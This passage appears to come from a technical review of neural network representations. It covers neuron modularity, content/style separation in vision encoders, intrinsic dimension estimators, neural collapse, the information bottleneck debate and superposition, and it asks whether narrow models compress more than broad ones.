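The training data also influence whether single neurons specialise. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argued from theory and experiments that non-negative activations make neurons selective for single factors. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when this happens in a simple linear network that uses as little energy as possible.

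Suppose a and b each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that represents only a needs an offset of 1 to keep its activation from going below zero, and so does a neuron that represents only b. In the simplest case, the best arrangement is the one with the smallest sum of squared offsets, which is 2 for these two neurons. A single neuron that represents a + b needs an offset of 2 if a and b can both be at their lowest together. Its squared offset is then 4, so separate neurons are better. If the data never combine a very low a with a very low b, and a + b never goes below −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared offset is only 1.44, so the mixed neuron is better.

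Dorrell and colleagues saw the same tendency in small nonlinear networks that output the position of one lit pixel. Removing extreme combinations from the data mixed the neurons' roles much more than adding correlations that left the extremes in place. If large vision models behave this way, narrow training could produce fewer dedicated neurons than broad training. A collection of crack photographs might include no very wide cracks in very thin concrete, while a broader collection is more likely to include the extremes of what it covers.

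Transformers often lack the pressure to represent each feature with a single neuron, because the vectors passed between their layers can have negative entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes layers with a "privileged basis", where the architecture somewhat favours features that line up with neurons, from representations such as word embeddings, where no direction is favoured over another. Even in a privileged basis, features often don't line up with neurons.

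However, neurons are not an arbitrary set of axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that individual neurons in language models carry information that a rotation-invariant analysis would miss, although some rotations align the models better than their own neurons do. It also cites Khosla and colleagues, who found that the neurons of different vision networks match one another better than randomly rotated axes would. This is not evidence of unit-level modules, because similar neurons in two networks can each take part in several functions.

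### Content and style in image encoders

For vision models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content (its objects and layout) from its style (its textures, colours and artistic rendering). They redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, making 640,000 training images. The contrastive objective trains one block to give similar vectors to the same scene in different styles, and the other to give similar vectors to different scenes in the same style. Training changes only Q, not the encoder.

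The test set showed each of 100 new scenes in each of 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. Style selectivity is the share of neighbours in the style block that have the same style as the image, divided by that share in the content block. Content selectivity is the equivalent ratio for content. A ratio of 1 means the two blocks retrieve the property equally well.

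The table gives both ratios for five of the encoders. Swin-Base is a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design.

| Encoder | Style, unit | Style, orthogonal | Style, linear | Content, unit | Content, orthogonal | Content, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.3 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
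| ViT-Base | 1.0 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| DINO ViT-Base | 1.7 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

No set of neurons in Swin-Base separated content from style. A rotation separated them fairly well, and a linear map did much better. When images put content and style in conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the content block tended to retrieve images with the same shape, and the style block tended to retrieve images with the same texture.

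The five ResNets that Saha and colleagues tested are the exception, since even the linear map gave ratios below 1.3. They suggest that ResNets encode style in a way that linear maps can't easily separate. It's also possible that little style information reaches the layer they tested, in which case the result would be about compression, not modularity. Convolution alone can't explain the low ratios, because ConvNeXt and the older VGG networks are also convolutional and show strong separation.

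These tests show that information about content and style lies in different subspaces. The researchers never ablated those subspaces in a vision model, so the tests don't show whether the encoder uses them for different purposes. The researchers suggest removing the content block as a natural next step, to see whether object recognition fails while texture judgements survive. Until someone does this, the evidence for vision models comes from decoding and is weaker than the evidence from the recurrent networks.

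### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

The scores rise as Q gets more freedom, so the map may be creating the modules it finds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched untrained, randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, with 100% accuracy on their intervention test. This general result doesn't apply to linear maps, so restricting the map to linear functions is a safeguard, but a linear map on hundreds of dimensions still has a lot of freedom.

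Saha and colleagues scored every map on held-out trials or images, so a map that had memorised its training examples would do badly. In the motion-and-colour networks, they also compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. Maps trained on shuffled targets reached 0.010.

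The method also failed in tests where it should fail. In the 11-task networks, it found almost no separation between comparing two stimuli and making the same comparison with a delay. The best scores across all settings were 0.05 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh. In Swin-Base, training on shuffled content and style labels gave selectivity ratios near 1. The researchers also tried to separate the content of digit images from the digit's category, which is impossible because the content determines the category. Among the ten nearest neighbours, the content block was about 1.8 times as accurate at retrieving the category as the supposed category block.

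The limit on the condition number is less reassuring because some of the maps for Swin-Base reached about 10,000, though most stayed well below the values at which a map becomes nearly impossible to invert. In the two-neuron example, a map with a condition number of 10,000 could separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. Good separation also appeared at much lower condition numbers, so the main result doesn't depend on these extreme maps, but reports of a high selectivity score should include the map's condition number.

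Together, the controls make it unlikely that Q itself creates the separation. They don't show that training produced it, because none of them applies the method to an untrained vision encoder, the case that caused problems for nonlinear maps. Redrawing a photograph in a painter's style changes colours and textures across the whole picture, and an untrained network might already represent those changes separately from the outlines of objects.

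In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested for separate subspaces without using a map trained to separate them. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers varied one process at a time, each mainly affected its own two-dimensional subspace, which was nearly perpendicular to the others. These subspaces had overlapped heavily at the start of training. So transformers can learn separate subspaces by themselves, at least when the data consist of independent parts.

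Ablating a subspace can also mislead. In a network like the one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), neurons 1 and 3 both carry a value x, neuron 2 stays at zero, and the output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2. Normally, only neuron 3 affects the output. But removing the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 changes the activations from (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes zero. That direction then seems to have carried the function, but the output changed because the ablation activated neuron 2, which is normally dormant. A good test therefore has to check whether part of the chosen subspace is inactive on ordinary inputs.

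### Comparing narrow and broad models

The scores are not enough to rank narrow models against broad ones. Saha and colleagues tested ResNet, VGG, ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and DINO encoders. They list CLIP among their software licences but report no content-style result for it or any other language-supervised encoder. They also didn't test a full VLM or a model trained for one narrow job, such as inspecting welds. Each vision score covers only one layer and comes from a single data split, without error bars.

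The nearest thing to a comparison is between the ordinary ViTs and the DINO ViTs of the same size, and it goes against the modularity claim. DINO learns without labels, so its objective is less specialised, but DINO ViT-Base scores higher than ViT-Base at the linear level for both style and content. Its neurons are also slightly selective, while ViT-Base's are not. The small versions show the same pattern, with linear-level scores of 14.2 for style and 8.9 for content in DINO, against 10.0 and 5.0 in the ordinary ViT. However, it isn't clear how much the training data differed, because the paper's model list cites the original DINO while its licence table lists DINOv2, which was trained on a much larger collection of images.

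*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) covers the caption-trained models, with a different measure. It examines what a representation must look like for simple readouts to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, readouts trained on red cars, blue cars and red buses should also work on blue buses. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, each image's vector must be a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts varying in perpendicular directions. The vector for a blue bus would then equal the blue car's plus the red bus's minus the red car's.

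Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders partly have this structure, and that encoders with more of it did better on unseen combinations. The structure corresponds roughly to the orthogonal level of the hierarchy, although the study measured geometry and not the effect of ablation. If broad training improves a model's handling of new combinations, the result is a reason to expect broad models to have more separate subspaces than specialised ones. A crack detector has less need to recombine concepts, so its training may never favour this separation.

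## Ways a representation can be compressed

A compressed representation may vary in few dimensions, place all images of a class at nearly the same point, or carry little information about which image the network received. A representation can have one of these properties without the others, so the claim that narrow models compress more needs a separate test for each.

### Counting the directions that vary

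To count dimensions, a researcher runs many images through a network, records the activation vectors at one layer, and subtracts their average. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix.

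Suppose a layer of four neurons has eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1. All four directions vary, but two of them account for most of the variance, so a sensible count lies somewhere between two and four. The participation ratio is

PR = (sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of the squared eigenvalues) = 10² ÷ 34 ≈ 2.9

Effective rank starts from each direction's share p of the total variance, which here gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. It is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and entropy is higher when the variance is more even:

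effective rank = exp(− sum of p ln p) = exp(1.19) ≈ 3.3

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both formulas give k. The participation ratio is lower in the example because squaring the eigenvalues reduces the influence of the weak directions. Neither number limits how many features a layer can represent, because superposition allows more features than dimensions.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists properties that any sensible measure of dimension should have. For example, it should give m for m equally strong directions, and it shouldn't change when all the data is rescaled or rotated. The participation ratio and effective rank have the listed properties. Another common measure, the number of principal components that together account for 90% of the variance, fails the first of these. It gives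 a reasonable 3 in the example, but 9 instead of 10 for ten equally strong directions.

Effective rank also depends on how the data is prepared. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calculates two kinds of effective rank for the same layers. One, RankMe, uses the singular values of the raw activations. For activations that average zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so RankMe would be about 3.8 in the example. The other first rescales every neuron to have the same variance. If each of the four directions lined up with one neuron, rescaling would make their variances equal and give an effective rank of 4. If each neuron mixed a strong direction and a weak one equally, rescaling would leave the effective rank at 3.3. The rescaled version therefore depends on how the representation lines up with its neurons, unlike the ordinary version,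 which rotation doesn't change.

### Dimensions along a curve

The participation ratio and the effective rank count straight directions, which can be misleading when the data lie on a curve. For example, points along a wire coil with ten turns, a radius of 1 and a total height of 2.45 vary about equally in width, depth and height, so both measures are close to 3. But the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point, so the coil's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed locally to describe where the points lie, is 1.

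The most common way to estimate intrinsic dimension in neural networks is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses the ratio μ = r₂ ÷ r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

The distribution of this ratio depends on the dimension. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. Only the nearest neighbour lies inside, and if the density of points is even at this scale, it's equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio is above 2 when the nearest neighbour falls within half the ball's radius. On a line, that region is half of the ball, so the ratio is above 2 for half of the points. On a surface it's a quarter of the ball, and in ten dimensions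 it's 1/1,024. In d dimensions,

share of points with a ratio above x = x⁻ᵈ

To estimate d, a researcher first measures the distances between all pairs of points and calculates the ratio μ for each point. The researcher then sorts the ratios to find, for each one, the share F of points whose ratio is no larger. Finally, the researcher plots −log(1 − F) against log μ and fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate of d.

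A quicker version uses only the median ratio μ, where F is one half, and gives d = log 2 ÷ log μ. A median of 2 gives one dimension, 1.07 gives about ten, and 1.007 gives about a hundred. In high dimensions the ratios are all close to 1, so small distortions in the distances can change the estimate a lot.

Facco and colleagues tested the full method on shapes of known dimension, with 2,500 points each. The estimate was 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. They leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few extreme values can distort the line. In a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, leaving out these points changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

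The estimate also depends on scale. With 1,000 points on the coil, nearly every point's two nearest neighbours are on its own stretch of wire, and the estimate is about 1. With only 50, many of the nearest neighbours are on adjacent turns, and the estimate moves towards 2, the dimension of the cylinder the wire wraps around. When the data are noisy, adding points can instead raise the estimate. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the expected 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates, because the neighbours were so close together that the noise affected their distances. Researchers should therefore repeat the estimate at several sample sizes and look for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues,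 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets researchers vary the scale directly.

### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They took 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension of each category separately and averaged the results. The estimates generally rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet networks, they peaked at 100 to 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network.

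The dimension estimates for the last hidden layer used about 2,000 images from all the categories. They ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 neurons. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. The networks also differed in depth and design, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing this dimension would make a network more accurate.

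Other experiments linked the low dimension to learning. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimated dimension was nearly the same at every layer. In a small network trained on MNIST digits with correct labels, the estimates fell towards the output. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the same network memorised its training set perfectly, but the estimates rose towards the output. So a low final dimension came with learning categories that generalise, and low training error alone didn't produce it.

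By the linear measure, the last hidden layer of VGG-16 needed about 200 principal components to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues then made artificial data with the same covariance but no curved structure, and the TwoNN estimate was about a hundred times higher. They concluded that the network's representations lie on low-dimensional but strongly curved surfaces, like the coil.

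Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in dimension in two smaller networks, one trained on pictures of clothing and the other on CIFAR-10 (*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). They measured the dimension of each class separately at two scales. Dimension can depend on scale: a sheet of paper has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules and two at the scale of the whole sheet. Training usually increased the dimension in early layers and reduced it in late ones, though in the CIFAR-10 network it increased the larger-scale dimension at every layer.

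They also proposed a reason for the late compression. The usual training algorithm adjusts the weights after each small batch of images, so the adjustments are noisy. Recanatesi and colleagues modelled this as random noise in the output weights and showed that, on average, it adds a penalty to the loss:

loss with noise ≈ ordinary loss + σ² × (sum of squared activations)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and the output weights use ten directions of its activity. Activity along the other 190 directions doesn't improve the answer but still adds to the penalty, so training tends to remove it. As this account predicts, adding noise to the weights or training with smaller batches produced stronger compression.

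One reason to expect narrow models to be more compressed is that a model with fewer outputs uses fewer directions of its representation, and training can remove the rest. However, when Recanatesi and colleagues trained their ResNet on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 instead of the ten of CIFAR-10, the dimension of the representation within each class didn't rise significantly. Measuring each class separately would miss any extra directions that only distinguish one class from another, so the whole representation may still have become higher-dimensional.

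*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) later showed that the rise in the early layers can't be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. Almost all network layers are Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer can bend or flatten a curve but can't turn it into a surface. The paper proves that true intrinsic dimension can therefore fall or stay the same from one layer to the next but can't rise, even when each class lies on its own separate surface.

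An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows how the estimated dimension can rise anyway. They brightened each MNIST digit by a random amount. This gave the images another way to vary, but their estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3 because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images. When they trained a network on these images, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell. The same network had shown no early rise on ordinary digits. The early layers were probably discarding the brightness, so other differences affected the distances again.

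Schulte and Rügamer found that TwoNN estimates rise and fall across layers together with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which effective rank is based on, in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. So the changes in TwoNN between layers mostly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, even though TwoNN seems to measure something quite different from effective rank. TwoNN and effective rank can still give very different numbers at any one layer, as they did for VGG-16.

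TwoNN also underestimates high dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer found that the error grows rapidly as the true dimension increases. If a general model's representations have a higher dimension than a narrow model's, TwoNN will tend to understate the difference.

### Collapsed classes

Researchers often continue to train a classifier after it has learned to label every training image correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan and colleagues found that the last layer's representation then takes on a very regular form, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

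- The vectors for images of the same class all move towards the class mean, until almost no variation is left within the class.
- The class means, measured from the overall average, become equal in length and equally far apart, like the corners of a regular triangle or tetrahedron. This shape is a simplex.
- The classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
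- The network in effect chooses the class whose mean is closest to the image's vector.

The angle between the means follows from the number of classes, C. Scale the means, measured from the overall average, to length 1. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of C terms equal to 1 and C(C − 1) terms equal to the cosine between two means:

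0 = C + C(C − 1) × cosine, so cosine = −1/(C − 1)

With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the means are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 classes the means are almost perpendicular.

Because the C class means add up to zero, any one of them is determined by the others, and together they span C − 1 dimensions. After full collapse, a classifier with 10 classes has 9 dimensions left, one with 1,000 classes has 999, and one that only distinguishes cracked from sound concrete has 1. If the classes are equally common, the variance is the same in all of these dimensions, so the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal C − 1.

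Neural collapse is a concrete mechanism for the claimed compression. Training a crack detector to output only "cracked" or "sound" rewards it for representing all cracked surfaces alike, whatever their colour or lighting. But the effect depends on the number of labels, which isn't quite the same as how narrow the task is. A model that sorts screws into 1,000 types could keep as many dimensions as an ImageNet classifier.

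Whether a representation can collapse fully also depends on the width of the layer. A ViT-Base represents each image with 768 numbers, too few for a simplex with 1,000 corners, which needs 999 dimensions. It can still bring each class close to a single point, but the class means can't all be equally far apart. For this model, collapse sets no useful limit on the number of dimensions.

Papyan and colleagues observed collapse in experiments, and later researchers have tried to explain why it happens. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that in deep ResNets and transformers, the weights with the lowest possible training loss produce an approximately collapsed representation, which gets closer to full collapse as the network gets deeper. The proof assumes classes of equal size and a penalty on large weights,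 and it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find those weights. In the paper's experiments on image datasets, deeper ResNets and vision transformers did collapse more.

The exact number of dimensions also depends on the loss function. If training minimises squared error and the final layer has no bias (a constant added to each score), the best arrangement has perpendicular class directions and uses C dimensions instead of C − 1.

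These results describe the last layer's response to training images. They don't imply that the earlier layers collapse, so a crack detector could still represent lighting in detail halfway through the network.

### Collapse without labels

Self-supervised models such as DINO train without labels, so their objective doesn't directly reward similar representations for all images of turtles. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that in these models, variation within a class collapses only along the directions that separate classes.

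They compared two measures. The ordinary one adds up the variance within two classes in all directions and divides it by the squared distance between the class means. The directional one uses only the variance along the line that joins the two means:

directional measure = (variance of one class along the line between the means) ÷ (distance between the means)²

Suppose the means of two equally common classes are 4 apart. Each class has a variance of 0.25 along the line between the means and a variance of 1 in each of 100 other directions. The ordinary measure is 200.5 ÷ 16, or about 12.5, so the classes seem to overlap heavily. But the directional measure is 0.25 ÷ 16, or about 0.016, and a classifier that used only position along this line could separate the classes well. The participation ratio of the whole representation is about 92. Full neural collapse would reduce it to 1.

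Luthra and colleagues trained four self-supervised methods, including DINOv2, on a subset of ImageNet. The directional measure fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary measure fell only slightly and sometimes rose for a time. Training made the classes easier to separate while keeping most of the variation within them.

They also proved that if a representation has low directional measures for two unrelated labellings of the same images, such as by shape and by colour, then the directions that separate the shapes must be nearly perpendicular to those that separate the colours. Self-supervised training made these directions nearly perpendicular for artificial images with independent shapes, sizes, colours and backgrounds. So a general model can have collapse-like structure for many tasks at once while its representation as a whole stays high-dimensional. The perpendicular directions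 are also a form of the orthogonal separation described in the previous section.

### Information about the image

A representation may have many dimensions and still reveal little about the image. Mutual information measures how much knowing the representation T reduces uncertainty about the image X:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the image before one sees the representation, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 equally likely images, 100 in each of 1,000 categories. Identifying one image takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. If the representation reveals only the category, 100 candidates remain, and identifying the image among them takes another log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. The representation therefore carries about 10 bits of information about the image.

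The table compares three imaginary representations of these images. The intrinsic dimension is that of the underlying shape on which the points lie.

| Representation | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Information about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image has its own point on the coil | 3 | 1 | 16.6 bits |
| Each image has its own point in a round 50-dimensional cloud | 50 | 50 | 16.6 bits |
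| Each category has fully collapsed to one corner of a simplex | 999 | 0 | 10 bits |

The collapsed representation is the least compressed of the three by participation ratio and the most compressed by the other two measures. The coil has few dimensions, but every image can still be identified from it. Extracting the details would require very precise measurements, because nearby images on the coil have almost identical vectors.

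### The information bottleneck dispute

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of deep neural networks via information*, used mutual information to argue that compression is central to deep learning. According to the information bottleneck principle, a good representation keeps what is useful for predicting the label Y and discards the rest of the input. One can express this as minimising

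I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much the information about the label matters relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 binary inputs. Throughout training, they estimated how much information each layer held about the input and the label by sorting each neuron's activation into one of 30 intervals, or bins. Each layer first gained information about the label, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. They attributed this loss to the noise in training and argued that it helps networks to generalise. If they were right, training on a narrow task would make a network discard information irrelevant to that task.

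*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) showed that the second phase depended on the activation function. The original networks used tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. If two images give a neuron total inputs of 0.5 and 0.8, tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.66, which fall into different bins. If the weights grow tenfold during training, the inputs become 5 and 8, and both outputs are so close to 1 that they fall into the same bin. The estimate then shows a loss of information, although the two outputs still differ slightly.

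ReLU, a more common activation function in vision networks, sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so 5 and 8 stay far apart. Saxe and colleagues found no comparable compression phase in ReLU networks, although these networks could generalise well. They also found compression in tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step, without the noise that was supposed to cause it. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks did compress information about that part, but they did so while learning the task, not in a separate later phase.

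*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2019) identified a more basic problem. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same vector. If different images also produce different vectors, each vector identifies its image exactly, however close together the vectors are. For a finite set of images, the true mutual information is then H(X) throughout training. For continuous inputs, it is typically infinite. The changes that researchers had measured therefore came from the binning.

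Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to each neuron's output, which makes mutual information finite and meaningful. They sometimes found compression in these noisy networks, and it happened when the vectors for images of the same class moved closer together. They concluded that the binned estimates in ordinary networks had mostly detected this clustering. The original experiments may therefore have found a real effect that was closer to neural collapse than to a literal loss of information.

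In a comparison of narrow and general models, a mutual information value is hard to interpret without the bin size or noise level. A wide bin ignores small differences between vectors that a later layer might be able to use.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing for particular kinds of information. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built an artificial classification task in which several combinations of simple features are interchangeable, like synonyms. They swapped one combination for an equivalent one and measured how much this changed a layer's vector, relative to the typical distance between the vectors of two different inputs. A value near zero means that the layer hardly distinguishes between the synonyms. With enough training examples, the later layers of deep networks treated equivalent combinations almost identically.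 A similar test on a crack detector could change the colour of the concrete and measure how much each layer's representation changes.

### Comparing two models fairly

All of these measures depend on how researchers collect the activations, so a difference between two models may come from the measurement. The most obvious choice is which layer to use. In the networks that Ansuini and colleagues tested, estimates near the peak were several times higher than those in the last hidden layer, so comparing the middle of one model with the end of another could produce a large difference by itself. Researchers can compare models with different numbers of layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also distinguish a model's last layer from its default output, which may include further rescaling or a projection into a space shared with text.

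Width limits the linear measures. A ViT-Base can't have a participation ratio above 768, while the largest DINOv3 model, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, can go much higher. Dividing by width doesn't make the models comparable, because a representation with ten equally strong directions would use 1.3% of the smaller model's dimensions and 0.24% of the larger one's. Greater width doesn't necessarily raise the measured dimension, though. When Recanatesi and colleagues doubled the width of one network's layers, the estimated dimension changed only slightly.

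The participation ratio also depends on the number of images. If D directions truly have equal variance, a sample of N images gives a ratio of about ND/(N + D). For 768 such directions, the ratio would be about 434 with 1,000 images and about 756 with 50,000. A researcher who used 1,000 images for one model and 50,000 for another could conclude that the first was far more compressed even if the two models were identical.

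Both models should also be tested on the same images, but no set of images is neutral. Photographs of welds may produce few dimensions in any model because they all look alike. ImageNet photographs vary far more, but a weld-inspection model's response to them reveals little about how it inspects welds. It makes sense to test both kinds and report the results separately. The number of categories in the test also matters. A fully collapsed classifier that has learned 1,000 categories will show at most 9 dimensions if the test includes only ten of them.

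Finally, researchers need to treat the image patches of both models in the same way. A ViT-Base's patch vectors together contain as many numbers as the original image. Averaging them leaves 768 numbers and can remove much of the information about where things are. The classification token also has 768 numbers, but it may contain different information. If researchers average the patches of only one model, that model may look more compressed just because of the averaging.

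## Superposition and its effect on modularity

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This complicates both claims about narrow models, because counting dimensions doesn't reveal this kind of compression, and features that share dimensions can be hard to divide into modules.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent whether a photograph contains fur, water, brick, feathers and wheels. If the features' directions must be perpendicular, the layer can represent only two of them. To represent all five, the network can point their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, in the order listed, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

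A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction. If the directions have length 1 and the photograph contains only fur, each reading is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and fur's. The reading is 1 for fur, 0.31 for its neighbours water and wheels, and −0.81 for brick and feathers. The readings for the four absent features are interference.

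The network can remove this interference with a ReLU, which zeroes the negative readings for brick and feathers. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU also zeroes the positive readings for water and wheels. This lowers the reading for fur, but making all five directions longer restores it. With a length of about 1.20 and a constant of about 0.45, the reading for fur is 1 and the others are 0.

This works only when features appear one at a time. If the photograph contains both fur and brick, the same settings give 0 for both and 0.45 for water, whose direction lies between theirs. If it contains all five features, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is for a photograph with none of them, so no decoder could tell the two photographs apart.

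Rare features seldom cause such errors. If each feature independently appears in one photograph in ten, two or more appear together in about 8% of photographs. If each appears in one photograph in a hundred, that falls to about 0.1%.

The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If the fur direction lines up with the second neuron, that neuron responds to all five features and the first responds to the other four. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a real example from a model trained on images and text, in which one neuron responds most to squares, circles and the colour pink.

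Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they also appear when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a chosen accuracy.

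### When packing pays

Elhage and colleagues studied when training produces such arrangements in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network squeezes n artificial features, x, into m dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ of the table W is the direction of feature i, and b holds the constants. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

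loss = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. When exactly one feature is present, with value 1, the errors add up over all the possible choices of that feature to

sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from representing features badly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. Because of the ReLU, directions that point away from each other add nothing to the second sum. In a purely linear network, they add as much as directions that point towards each other, and representing more features than dimensions never reduces the loss.

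A network with two dimensions for representing five features of unequal importance stored more of them when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

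Another version, with ten features and five neurons, also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network did not represent the other five. When they were present 5% to 8% of the time, the network represented eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. When they were rarer still, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

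If all the features' directions have equal length, the fraction of a dimension each feature gets is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between its direction and every feature's direction, including its own. In the pentagon, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, so the five features together use two dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this fraction a feature's capacity and shows that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

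### How wide a layer has to be

The width needed depends on the decoder. Suppose a single dimension stores two features as opposites, so that its activation is the first feature minus the second, and each feature is present in 1% of images. A ReLU decoder makes mistakes only when both features are present, and recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A researcher who used only a linear decoder might wrongly conclude that the layer does not store the features.

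Shi and colleagues review more general results on how wide a layer must be to represent d features when at most k are present at once. The layer needs a width of roughly k² log d for one fixed linear map to recover every allowed combination. A decoder that searches for a small set of features consistent with the activation vector can do this with a width of roughly k log(d/k), if the feature directions are suitable.

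Both widths depend much more on k than on d. Going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles log d, while doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples the width for the linear map. A model that handles every kind of photograph might therefore not need a much wider layer than one that handles a few kinds, if a single photograph contains about as many features in both cases.

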